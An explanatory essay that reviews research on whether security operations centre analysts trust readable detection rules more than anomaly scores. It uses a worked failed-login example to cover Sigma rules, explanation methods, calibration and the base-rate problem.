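# Rules or scores: what security operators trust when an alert is serious

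## What does a security operator see when an alert arrives?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion and handles the alerts that its software raises. Some SOCs work for a single organisation and others sell the service to many. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) says a typical team has two to ten people, though the largest centres employ hundreds and operate around the clock. Operators are the people who examine the alerts and decide what to do about them.

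An alert usually comes from either a rule or an anomaly score. A rule is a readable condition that a person can check against the data by hand. An anomaly score is a number that a statistical model gives an event to show how unusual it was. Many papers on intrusion detection assert that operators trust rules more. Judging that claim requires knowing something about the work operators do and what each kind of alert contains.

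### From logged event to decision

Computers, firewalls and network sensors record events such as logins and connections. Detection software reads these records as they arrive and raises an alert when they meet its conditions. A central system, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects the records and alerts and lets operators search both. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial security operations center (SOC) where all alerts come from signatures, which are rules people write to match known attacks. The sensor Suricata applies one set of signatures to network traffic, and a second set, in the Sigma format, runs on server and firewall logs.

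Tier 1 operators, who are often junior, see alerts first and either close or escalate each one. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes tier 3 as handling major incidents and hunting for intruders without waiting for an alert.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers on the team spent about fourteen months as tier 1 staff in a university SOC. The paper prints one of the SOC's tickets with the addresses blacked out. The ticket lists a severity ("Warning"), the name of the signature, the internal and external addresses, and the web domain that matched. The domain is four common words joined by hyphens, the default pattern of a tunnelling service that has lawful users but that at least one hacking group has used to control infected machines. The ticket's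 writer admits they don't know the cause and asks the recipient to confirm whether the traffic is legitimate.

To investigate an alert, the operator checks the external address against threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address at the time, and traces the device to a person. Each query depends on the answer to the one before. Banstola and colleagues found that operators spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements. Kersten and colleagues had five junior operators think aloud through 400 investigations and found that they often relied on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence.

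An operator can make the correct decision about an alert without understanding it. Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of their answers, but they identified the actual cause in only 39% of their explanations.

Software agents built on large language models now do part of this work. Banstola and colleagues built one that performs the lookups and drafts a report; analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases but kept the final decision. Handing that decision to an agent is harder. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related ones. The paper's own design, in which one agent challenges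 another's proposed verdict, missed 3.1% but still sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person.

### What a mistake costs

Nearly all alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a true attack. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an operator who closes the real one usually ends the inquiry. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, gives the example of the breach at the American retailer Target, where security software raised alerts that went unnoticed among the many others. It also cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

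The opposite mistake wastes a colleague's time if the operator only escalates. It can do much more harm if the operator acts, because disconnecting a machine from the network to shut out an intruder also halts whatever the machine was doing for the business.

### The same event as a rule and as a score

Suppose that at 02:14 one night a file server records 34 failed logins in 47 seconds, all from the address 10.20.4.17. That address belongs to another server in the same organisation, the one that runs the nightly billing. A signature for more than 20 failures in 60 seconds would look like this in the Sigma format:

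```
title: Failed login
name: failed_login
logsource:
  category: authentication
detection:
  selection:
    event.outcome: failure
  condition: selection
---
title: Repeated failed logins from one address
correlation:
  type: event_count
  rules:
    - failed_login
  group-by:
    - source.ip
  timespan: 60s
  condition:
    gt: 20
```

The part above the dashes selects failed login records, and the part below counts them. The `group-by` line keeps a separate count for each source address, so thirty people at different addresses who each mistype a password once do not trigger an alert. The `timespan` line sets the time window, and `gt: 20` ("greater than 20") triggers the alert on the twenty-first failure within it.

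Even a rule this simple has details that a reader can get wrong. Suricata's nearest equivalent is `detection_filter: track by_src, count 20, seconds 60`. Cisco's *detection_filter Keyword Example* works through a password-guessing attack with the count set to 5, and the first five matches raise no alert, so a count of 20 means "more than 20". With a count of 20 and the same 60 seconds, the `threshold` keyword in its basic mode alerts on the twentieth match and then restarts the count, according to Suricata's manual page *Thresholding Keywords*. Whoever writes the rule also chooses the number. Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address*, a rule in commercial use, alerts at 100 failures a minute. It counts by clock minute, so a burst of 150 split evenly across two clock minutes gives two counts of 75 and no alert.

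The operator can count the 34 records in the SIEM, compare the total with 20, and confirm within a minute or so whether the event broke the rule. The count doesn't establish the cause. Datadog's *Multiple failed login attempts*, the guidance for a similar rule, warns that services trying to log in with recently expired credentials can trigger it. A billing program whose password expired at midnight would produce this pattern, and an intruder on the billing server might too. Elastic's *Potential External Linux SSH Brute Force Detected* directs the operator to the user names and the source address. Thirty-four different names would suggest guessing. One name repeated 34 times fits the expired password better, although attackers also make repeated attempts on single accounts.

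Now the same event from a model:

```
02:15   host 10.20.4.17   anomaly score 0.97   threshold 0.90
```

Detectors of this sort start from a record of normal activity. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the American standards agency NIST, describes a training period of days or weeks in which the software builds a profile of each user, host or network, using measures such as the number of failed logins on a host. Afterwards the software scores how far current activity departs from the profile and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

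This alert shows the operator only that the score of 0.97 exceeds the threshold of 0.90. The operator can also read the list of the model's inputs if the vendor documents them, and can see how earlier alerts with scores this high turned out if the SOC has kept a history. The log records are still available, but nothing in the alert points to the failed logins, so the operator may start by looking at the wrong thing. In 2007, NIST listed among the drawbacks of anomaly detection that analysts often find it difficult to work out why such an alert arose and whether it is accurate.

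Signatures can also miss an attack when a small detail changes. In NIST's example of an infected email attachment, a signature for the file name "freepics.exe" fails as soon as the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Likewise, someone who tries fifteen passwords a minute never triggers the failed-login rule, but a model whose training data contains no failed logins by the billing server may give those fifteen attempts a high score. Readable rules can also detect unfamiliar events. A normality rule describes ordinary behaviour ("the billing server logs in to the file server once a night, between two and three, and succeeds"), and an event that matches no such rule raises an alert.

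### Words for being wrong

A false positive is an alert on harmless activity, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alert. NIST notes that reducing one usually increases the other. A SOC manages this tradeoff by setting the alert threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 would remove the 02:15 alert, whichever of the two explanations is true. Lowering it to 0.80 would catch more attacks but also flag more unusual but harmless activity.

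The expired password is hard to classify because the signature worked as its author intended. Tsegai and colleagues use the term benign trigger for an alert whose rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern with a legitimate cause. Moosmann and colleagues observe that researchers disagree on whether to count these as false positives. This affects how to read published error rates, since one SOC may count an alert as a false positive when another would count it as a correct match.

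The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is tiny in most networks, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the alerts it marks as 70% likely to be attacks prove to be attacks. An anomaly score is not guaranteed to be calibrated, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it is. The 0.97 might mean only that this minute was stranger than 97% of the minutes in the training period, in which case an ordinary day contains about 43 minutes at least as strange.

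### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An operator can read the failed-login signature directly, because its text is the condition that the engine evaluates. Some machine-learning models are readable in the same way, such as a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree with a few branches. Most models that output anomaly scores are not, but a developer can run a separate procedure on the finished model to produce an explanation.

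Such a procedure may explain one alert. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, do this by giving each input, or feature, a weight for its importance. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the event, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that event. SHAP takes the difference between the event's score and the model's average score and divides it among the features, using a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. For the alert at 02:15, SHAP might start from an average of 0.15 and add 0.52 for failed logins in the past minute, 0.21 for the proportion of logins that failed and 0.09 for the time since the last success, giving a score of 0.97. The operator now knows to look at the logins but, as with the signature, still doesn't know whether they are an attack.

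Other procedures explain a whole model, often by building a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original. A developer runs many events through the original model, records its outputs, and fits a small decision tree or a set of rules to reproduce them. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the surrogate and the original give the same output. At 95% fidelity, they disagree on one event in twenty, and the operator's current alert may be one of those. Fidelity also doesn't measure accuracy, since an attack that both models miss still counts as agreement.

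A signature is a rule that triggers an alert. A line from a surrogate ("more than 18 failures in a minute: alert") can look just like one on screen, but it only approximates the separate calculation that triggered the alert.

### Trust and reliance

Trusting a detector is different from acting on it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which draws on studies of pilots and plant operators among others, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust guides but does not determine. People may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators also sometimes act on alerts they doubt, for example by isolating a server because the SOC's written procedure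 requires it.

Lee and See want appropriate reliance, which depends partly on how well trust matches what the system can do. They also call this match "calibration", which is different from the calibration of a score. Trust beyond the system's capability leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

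An operator can trust the 02:15 alert too much or too little. One who takes the broken rule as proof of an attack may disconnect the billing server, then learn in the morning that a password had expired and no invoices went out. This is over-reliance, acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Another operator, who has seen the same alert after each of the last four password changes, may close it at a glance when this time there is an intruder on the server. A score can lead to the same two errors. One operator may read 0.97 as near certainty, while another dismisses it because the model has raised so many false alarms.

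Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (how well the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They expect operators to trust a system more when they can understand how it works and its workings seem to suit the situation. This gives the claim about rules some theoretical support, because operators can read how a signature works. But an operator can understand every line of the failed-login rule without knowing its performance, such as how often it fires on expired passwords. Operators who see only a score have little besides past performance on which to base their trust, and they don't have that either if their SOC never recorded how its alerts turned out.

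## Do security operators prefer rules to scores, and why?

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, give two reasons for turning an anomaly detector into a set of readable rules. The first is that security operators, to avoid errors and losses, "tend to trust human-understandable rules" over labels and numbers from models they cannot follow. The second is that firewalls and intrusion detection systems such as Snort already run on rules, so an organisation could load the extracted rules straight into them. That would be a good reason even if no operator ever read the rules. The first reason depends on what operators think, and a handful of research teams have asked them.

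### Where the claim comes from

Li and colleagues cite no study for the sentence. Further down the same page, they write that operators worry about the gap between a model's prediction and human understanding, and cite DeepAID, a 2021 method for explaining anomaly detectors. This reference gives little support, because Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, list DeepAID among the explanation methods that researchers developed without yet involving the security staff who would use them. Li and colleagues also cite a study that asked operators for their views, *99% False Positives* (2022) by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, but they cite it on alert fatigue.

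Their experiments don't test the claim either. The authors judge the extracted rules partly by their fidelity to the original model, which they describe as indicating how far people can trust the explanation. But fidelity measures how closely one program matches another, and a person could distrust a perfect copy. One table has a column headed "Human Understanding". In its first row, the rule for normal traffic requires a mean packet size above 101.68, a flooding attack has a mean of 57.33, and the authors explain that such attacks use small packets. They add in a footnote that this understanding is their own and may not reflect that of security experts in general.

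In an appendix, they acknowledge that the most appropriate test of trust would be a trial in which security experts inspect the rules. Such a trial is hard to organise because it would need enough participants to cancel out individual opinion, and they observe that even papers at leading venues commonly use measures such as fidelity instead.

*Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops the same method further and repeats the claim, again without a citation. Its evaluation adds a fourth dataset and comparisons with two established explanation methods, but no trial with operators, and its plans for future work don't mention one.

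One of their tables shows a problem that a trial might catch. For each of four attacks, it lists measured values beside the conditions of normality that the attack supposedly fails. The second attack plants a malicious script in a web page, and all three of its values satisfy the conditions. One condition allows a variance in packet size of up to 107,333.64, and the attack's variance was 87,446.91. An operator who checked these conditions by hand, as a readable rule makes it easy to do, would find nothing abnormal.

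### Eighteen practitioners compare rules and models

Mink and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what practitioners think. They interviewed 18 people for about an hour each between November 2021 and September 2022. Participants were hard to find, and personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Upwork worked best. Only two worked as security analysts. The others were seven managers, three engineers, three researchers, two developers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Participants had between one and 32 years of experience.

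Ten of the 18 participants knew both rules and machine learning. Four knew only rules and four knew only machine learning, so these eight were comparing an approach they had worked with to one they hadn't. One of the two security analysts knew both.

The interviewers let participants define the terms. Participants broadly used "rules" to mean explicit patterns that take human expertise to produce, and "machine learning" to mean anything that learns its patterns from data. Their rules were therefore signatures, whereas Li and colleagues use an algorithm to generate theirs. A preference for signatures may not extend to rules generated by an algorithm.

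The table gives the number of participants who mentioned each point.

| Point mentioned | Machine learning | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in classifying events correctly | 15 | 9 |
| Weakness in classifying events correctly | 17 | 9 |
| Good usability | 4 | 7 |
| Poor usability | 13 | 2 |
| Efficient in some respect | 6 | 4 |
| Inefficient in some respect | 9 | 3 |
| Adaptable to a new environment | 6 | 3 |

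Rules come out well ahead on usability, which here covers setting a tool up, understanding its output and acting on it. The figures need careful reading because they count people who raised a point, and one person could praise and criticise the same tool. The interviewers also asked mainly about machine learning and used other tools as a comparison, which is probably why machine learning drew more comments, including praise, in almost every row. Only two participants complained about the usability of rules, perhaps because few were thinking about it.

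Participants' reasons are more informative than the counts. One engineer, who had a year's experience and knew only rules, said it was "definitely easier" with rules to trace a flag back to the condition that caused it, and much harder with machine learning to see why one event raised a flag and another didn't. A manager with 25 years' experience compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong, but people then have to spend time finding out what. The operator who receives the 0.97 for the billing server has much the same problem.

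The same engineer said that anyone can correct a rule by adding a clause, while correcting a model means collecting many examples of the case it gets wrong and training it again. One of the researchers described writing a quick rule against a new threat to gain time for a lasting fix. For the billing server, someone could take a few minutes to add a clause that ignores failed logins for an hour after each scheduled password change, but the clause would also ignore an intruder's failed logins during that hour.

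Participants also thought false positives were easier to control with rules, because an author can narrow a rule to its target. A model has to generalise, and the researcher who wrote quick rules said that keeping its false alarms very low can mean losing many real detections. The manager with the engine light said that customers annoyed by false alarms replace the product. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and a second tool may catch them.

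Mink and colleagues, citing Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, add that over time a SOC can fairly easily handle rules that fire as intended on harmless activity. An operator who has already seen an expired password trigger a rule knows what to check the next time.

A developer gave a further reason, about accountability. The developer said that statistical products sell less well than signature-based ones because people can't explain them, and nobody wants a tool like that when something goes wrong. Another participant said that showing customers the evidence makes results more convincing, but that remark was about explanations of models. If people need to justify a decision to somebody else, a well-explained score might let them do that too.

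One researcher said that security people get nervous about a result with 72% confidence because they want to be either right or wrong: "you don't want to be 72% confident." That wish is understandable, because the operator must either disconnect the server or leave it running. It is less convincing as an objection to scores, because an operator looking at a broken rule is also uncertain but has no figure for that uncertainty.

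### What the same people said for scores

The researcher who was nervous about the 72% result also said that a confidence figure offers another way to judge whether results are good. Fourteen of the 18 thought such a figure would be helpful, and seven had already seen one in their tools. One manager would require a person to investigate any result below 70%, a policy that would not cover the researcher's 72% result. The manager added that the number is easy to explain to the business people who own the risk.

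There are two caveats to the fourteen participants' approval of confidence. First, the interviewers showed four kinds of explanation, and nearly everyone liked nearly all of them at first. Confidence had the fewest approvals: fifteen participants approved of highlighting the features behind a decision, and sixteen each approved of showing similar past cases and showing the object's own history. Second, the confidence example was a file "predicted as malicious with 90% confidence", which reads as a probability. An anomaly score of 0.97 looks similar but may mean something quite different.

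Participants also distinguished between two uses of an explanation. Ten wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the event. Several thought confidence would help them check the model, but nobody mentioned it in connection with understanding the event.

Participants didn't find every rule readable, either. The manager who mentioned the engine light said that when a signature fires and nobody knows what it means, people ask "Who wrote the signature?" and go looking for the author. Complicated rules written by somebody else are common in practice, and for a tier 1 operator on a night shift, the author may work at another company. One researcher saw little difference between finding errors in rules and finding them in models. For both, the researcher runs the detector over historical data and looks for false positives, because reading it isn't enough.

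Some of the praise for models concerned attacks that no rule describes. A developer argued that nobody can write a rule for everything. One of the two security analysts, who had ten years' experience, said there was now too much data for people to handle with manual methods and heuristics, and called machine learning a good tool for this. The analyst had worked only with machine learning, so the remark has the same limitation as the engineer's preference for rules.

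A researcher pointed out that attackers can also work out which rules a network uses, by sending enough traffic, and then avoid them. Rules also go out of date. The manager estimated that signatures written by even their best people lasted 30 to 90 days, compared with roughly 90 days to six months for a model, and said that keeping rules current takes an "army of analysts".

Mink and colleagues stress that practitioners cared about accuracy, because researchers had tended to treat the lack of explanations as the main obstacle to machine learning in security. But ten participants named accuracy as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten also named usability. A readable detector with too many false alarms would probably disappoint these people about as much as an accurate one they couldn't use.

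Many operators didn't have to choose between rules and scores. Ten used rules and machine learning together, and six said that machine learning should not work alone. One researcher said that rules make over 90% of detections and that models are used to look for patterns people cannot see. A manager who was wary of automated responses wanted a human to be "the final button pusher", but that concern applies equally to automated responses triggered by rules.

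The interviews ended before some SOCs began using software agents to look up addresses and draft reports, and Mink and colleagues do not try to generalise from 18 people. Within those limits, the study supports a narrower claim than the one in Li and colleagues' paper. Practitioners found rules easier to trace and repair, but many still wanted models and numbers.

### Does it matter who wrote the rule?

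A smaller study suggests that operators may like rules for more than their readability. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) describes work on FortiInsight, commercial software that monitors employees for deliberate or accidental misuse of an organisation's data. The product raises one kind of alert when someone breaks a written policy and another when a model flags behaviour as unusual for that person. The researchers, some of whom worked for the product's maker, interviewed the head of the security group at a large customer.

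The team's manager valued the policy alerts more than the model's. The team's own staff had set up the policies, at least in part, and so understood what triggered them, while the model was a black box. This is one manager's account of one team. Eight people also answered a survey, but it asked them to rate tasks. "Find user performing anomalous activity" tied for the highest rating, at 4.63 out of 5, so the respondents wanted to find anomalies even though their leader had little use for the alerts meant to identify them.

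The leader's explanation combines two reasons why people can understand a policy. They can read it, and they wrote it and remember why. Only the first applies to a vendor's signature or to a rule that an algorithm extracts from a model. If authorship matters more than readability, converting a model into rules will win less trust than Li and colleagues expect. The manager in Mink and colleagues' study had the text of a signature but still needed to find the person who wrote it.

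Familiar policies can also be very noisy. The customer had over 15,000 users, and its policies produced nearly 900,000 alerts in 27 months, including 140,000 in one week. An analyst there traced the spikes to problems setting up the policies and, later, introducing a new one. One account that belonged to no real person triggered more than 100,000 alerts by repeating the same action in the same application. Even after the researchers removed the worst of this noise, over 13,500 users had triggered at least one alert. It is useful that the group knew why its alerts fired, but an alert that nearly every employee eventually triggers is poor evidence against any of them.

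SOCs get many of their rules from outside. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial SOC that takes its Suricata rules from public and commercial collections and adds some of its own. They examined about 290,000 rule versions and some 30 million alerts from two customers over about eleven months. A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts, and the great majority never fired.

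During the same period the SOC reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. That ratio exaggerates the burden on operators, because the researchers counted alerts from rules that the SOC had already silenced for being too noisy. The SOC also reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Still, readable rules don't guarantee a manageable number of alerts.

Teuwen and colleagues wanted to know what makes a rule noisy. They compared rules that had helped to detect incidents with rules that mostly wasted time, interviewed experienced rule designers and then tested their ideas statistically. Three habits caused significantly more unnecessary work:

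- detecting a proxy, something that tends to accompany malicious behaviour, in place of the behaviour itself
- setting no limit on how often the rule may repeat its alert
- failing to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones

The failed-login signature for the billing server has the third fault, since it fires after 21 failures whether or not a login then succeeds. Rules that look for a more general characteristic also made more work, although designers believe these rules catch more variants of an attack. Mink and colleagues' participants described much the same tradeoff for models. Even though a rule can be read, its author still has to choose between a narrow rule that raises few alerts and a broad one that raises many.

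The researchers found that the noisy rules could be improved with features Suricata already has, so the engineer who said that a rule is easy to correct was right about the technology. But most of the updates that Teuwen and colleagues observed changed only the descriptive information attached to a rule, not its detection conditions, and earlier research had found the same. They also report, from earlier interviews at several SOCs, that teams tune purchased rule collections by disabling rules, and that few have a regular way for operators to report false positives back. In another study, an operator blamed a colleague, a rule engineer, for a noisy rule that the operator then had to deal with. An operator in that position can read the rule but gains nothing from someone else's ability to fix it.

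Even when a rule correctly shows why an alert fired, the operator must also work out whether it matters, because many alerts come from benign activity or failed attacks. Teuwen and colleagues cite research in which almost half of all alerts were benign triggers, like the one from the expired password, and about a quarter were failed attack attempts. They also cite Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for the finding that most false positives correspond to benign behaviour.

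### A score with reasons attached

If operators mainly want reasons, a score that comes with reasons might satisfy them. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 24. Their sample is much closer to the operators this section asks about than Mink and colleagues' was. All participants had at least a year's experience and an active role in handling alerts or investigating incidents. Nine of the interviewees worked in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, which tends to favour well-connected people.

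The survey included pictures of dashboards that showed confidence scores, timelines and the features behind a model's decision. Some interviewees also judged explanations that an OpenAI model had written for realistic alerts. The study is therefore more relevant to current practice than the older interviews, but it did not compare rules with scores.

The paper's most striking claim is that participants were consistently willing to accept a less accurate model's output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. If true, this is both encouraging and worrying, because it means a good explanation can make up for a worse detector in the user's eyes. The claim appears in the abstract, but the body of the paper gives no survey figure to support it. The closest evidence is one interviewee's remark that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the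 time, and that experience with the tool would show which times those were. This is a hopeful view that leaves out what might happen the other 40% of the time, and it does not show that operators would accept a less accurate detector.

It is also in tension with Mink and colleagues' study, in which some customers throw out a product because of its false alarms. The two can be partly reconciled, because a manager choosing a product thinks about thousands of alerts, while an interviewee looking at one well-explained alert has no false alarms to consider.

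The interviews make it clearer what operators consider a good reason. One senior participant said that a confidence figure would mean more "if I have some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the logs or past incidents that support a 92% verdict on a phishing email. Another complained that a popular detection product lacked information about the organisation it was protecting. Others wanted to see that a web domain was already known to be malicious, or how one alert connected to the next. During triage, they wanted short explanations that put the next step first, and one said they ignored long ones.

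Bare scores and typical signatures both lack information about the systems involved and their history. An alert from the failed-login rule, for example, does not show that the source address belongs to the billing server, that its password expired at midnight or that the same thing happened after the last change. Perhaps the operators in these studies want context, and prefer rules because rules supply the first piece of it. That would fit with Mink and colleagues' study, in which nine participants wanted explanations to help them understand the event. Rastogi and colleagues also cite Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic on the need for alerts that are reliable, explainable and useful in context.

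It is unclear how much explanation is enough. Rastogi and colleagues propose a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. They based the curve on interviewees' statements, which they coded for the complexity of the explanation and the level of trust, and averaged the results. The ratings they print for ten interviewees don't show the fall. Statements about simple explanations have trust scores of 4 or 5 out of 10, those about moderately complex ones have 6 or 7, and those about the most complex have 8 or 9. The decline may appear in the data they left out for lack of space. As other evidence of overload, some interviewees described skipping material they had no time for, and others indicated that long or obscure justifications might make them doubt the system's reliability or ignore the explanation. Both are good reasons to keep explanations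 short in triage, though the remarks about doubt concern how people might react and don't show that anyone had lost trust.

### Liking a tool and being right with it

The evidence so far all comes from what people told a researcher. For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) also watched operators work. The US Navy lent them six people from its SOCs, three of them with a year's experience or less. It also paid for time at a testing centre with a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses. The researchers attacked this network while the operators tried to follow events through two machine-learning tools, using each for 75 minutes and thinking aloud.

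One tool was a commercial malware detector that scored files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious). The other, Situ, gave network traffic an anomaly score. The study shows how people react to scores they don't understand, but it cannot show a preference for rules because it included no rule-based tool for comparison.

The malware detector reported 100% confidence in every score. One operator found this suspicious and asked, "Why trust this score?" The question was sensible, because a confidence level that never changes cannot help anyone tell a good result from a bad one. The operator thought the scores seemed accurate but wanted to know why the tool considered a file malicious.

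Situ caused deeper confusion. The researchers explained beforehand how it calculated its scores and answered questions, but in the group discussion afterwards only one of the six participants said they understood the scores. Of the others, one chose their own cut-off, then dismissed high-scoring events that involved little data. Another looked mainly at which addresses were communicating. A third understood that the scores should help to piece together a sequence of attacks but couldn't decide which anomalies deserved a closer look. Some did not realise that an anomalous event isn't necessarily malicious.

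On average, 57% of the operators' conclusions that they had found malicious activity were wrong with Situ, against 28% with the malware detector. The comparison is rough because the detector marks files as malicious, so a cautious operator can simply repeat its verdict, while Situ leaves the inference to the operator. The operator who claimed to understand the scores did best with Situ, with four correct conclusions and the lowest rate of false ones. People who favour understandable detectors would predict this, but it is the result of one operator out of six, and the same person had the highest rate of false conclusions with the malware detector.

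Afterwards the researchers asked whether the operators would use the tools at work, and counted the positive and negative comments. All the comments about Situ were positive, and those about the malware detector were overwhelmingly so. On a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, both tools had scored below the usual average of 68 out of 100, Situ with about 65 and the detector with about 57. So the operators were keener on Situ, even though they had made more mistakes with it and five of the six had not claimed to understand its scores. They liked it because it let them explore what an attacker was doing. One called this better than "waiting for a light to turn red". The manager in Mink and colleagues' study made much the same complaint about machine learning in general.

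What operators say they prefer is good evidence of why a team buys a product, silences it or asks for changes. It also suggests testable explanations, such as that people trust a rule more when a colleague wrote it. It is much weaker evidence of which alerts they rely on, since operators also act on alerts they doubt. Liking a tool also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the Navy's operators were enthusiastic about Situ but wrong more often than right when they used it. None of these studies gave operators the same alerts both as broken rules and as scores, so they can't show which form operators would act on or which would lead them to the right decision.

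## What does a score tell an operator, and when is it the better signal?

An anomaly score is usually not a probability, even when it falls between 0 and 1. The probability of an attack would help an operator choose between responses, which a broken rule alone cannot do. But a SOC can estimate that probability only if it has a long record of how past alerts turned out.

### What an anomaly score measures

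Anomaly scores often come from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the event from them. Developers train it on ordinary activity, so it reconstructs ordinary events accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the mismatch, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

Suppose such a model describes each minute of a server's activity with four inputs, and the minute with 34 failed logins comes out like this:

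| Input, scaled from 0 to 1 | Actual | Reconstructed | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failed logins | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Share of logins that failed | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Number of user names | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Data transferred | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The average of the last column is 0.32. If ordinary minutes have errors near 0.01, this minute was very unusual. The calculation doesn't involve attacks, and the model may never have processed one. An expired password and an intruder would get the same score if they produced the same four inputs.

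An error of 0.32 means little to anyone who doesn't know the model. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) notes that such scores are hard to interpret and that scores from different algorithms are often not comparable. Developers therefore convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Röchner and colleagues point out that the result isn't necessarily a good probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

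A more elaborate method, Gaussian scaling, assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and converts each one according to how many standard deviations it is above the average. A converted score of 0.97 means 2.17 standard deviations above average. About 1.5% of a bell curve is above that point, or 15,000 events in every million. If 100 of those million events were attacks and all 100 scored above 0.97, attacks would still make up less than 1% of the events with such scores.

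Gaussian scaling can also give strange events probabilities that are too low, because their extreme scores raise both the average and the standard deviation. Röchner and colleagues replace the average with measures that extreme values affect less, such as the median. They tested the change on 21 datasets with 11 detection algorithms and found that it can improve the probabilities for outliers. But these are only probabilities that an event is an outlier, and an outlier can be harmless, like the billing server with an expired password.

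Even "calibrated" in a product's documentation may refer only to how rare a score is. *Merlion* (2021), the paper on a software library for time series, uses "calibration" for converting all its detectors' scores to the same bell curve, so that a score beyond 3 is equally rare whichever detector produced it. This makes detectors easier to compare, but the score doesn't give the chance of an attack.

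### Why most alerts are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that the chance that an alert is real depends heavily on how common attacks are. People tend to overlook this when they judge probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Take a network that carries a million flows a day, where a flow is the record of one connection, and suppose that 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. It raises 99 true alerts. It also raises about 1,000 false ones, because 0.1% of 999,900 is a large number compared with 99. Bayes' rule, the formula for working back from an alert to its cause, gives the chance that any one alert is real:

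```
P(attack | alert)

            P(attack) × P(alert | attack)
  = -------------------------------------------------------------
    P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(benign) × P(alert | benign)

               0.0001 × 0.99
  = --------------------------------  =  0.09
    0.0001 × 0.99  +  0.9999 × 0.001
```

The vertical bar means "given", so the first line is the probability of an attack given an alert. It is only 9%, even though most people would call this detector extremely accurate. Catching every attack would raise it only to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Axelsson concluded from the same reasoning that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

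Axelsson's example was a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and had a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson believed that staff would soon ignore alarms if half of them were false. He had to base this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested it with intrusion alarms.

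The formula doesn't depend on how a detector works, so it applies equally to rules. A signature that catches 99% of attacks and fires on 0.1% of benign flows is also right in 9% of its alerts, however easy it is to read. Among the published test results that Axelsson compared, the best signature detector came close to his target, and so did one statistical model of program behaviour. Other detectors of both kinds had false alarm rates about ten or more times too high. These results are more than 25 years old, and the signature detectors ran on simulated traffic. An operator who trusts rules because they raise fewer false alarms may be right about the particular rules on their network, and the SOC can measure whether that is so.

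### From a score to a probability

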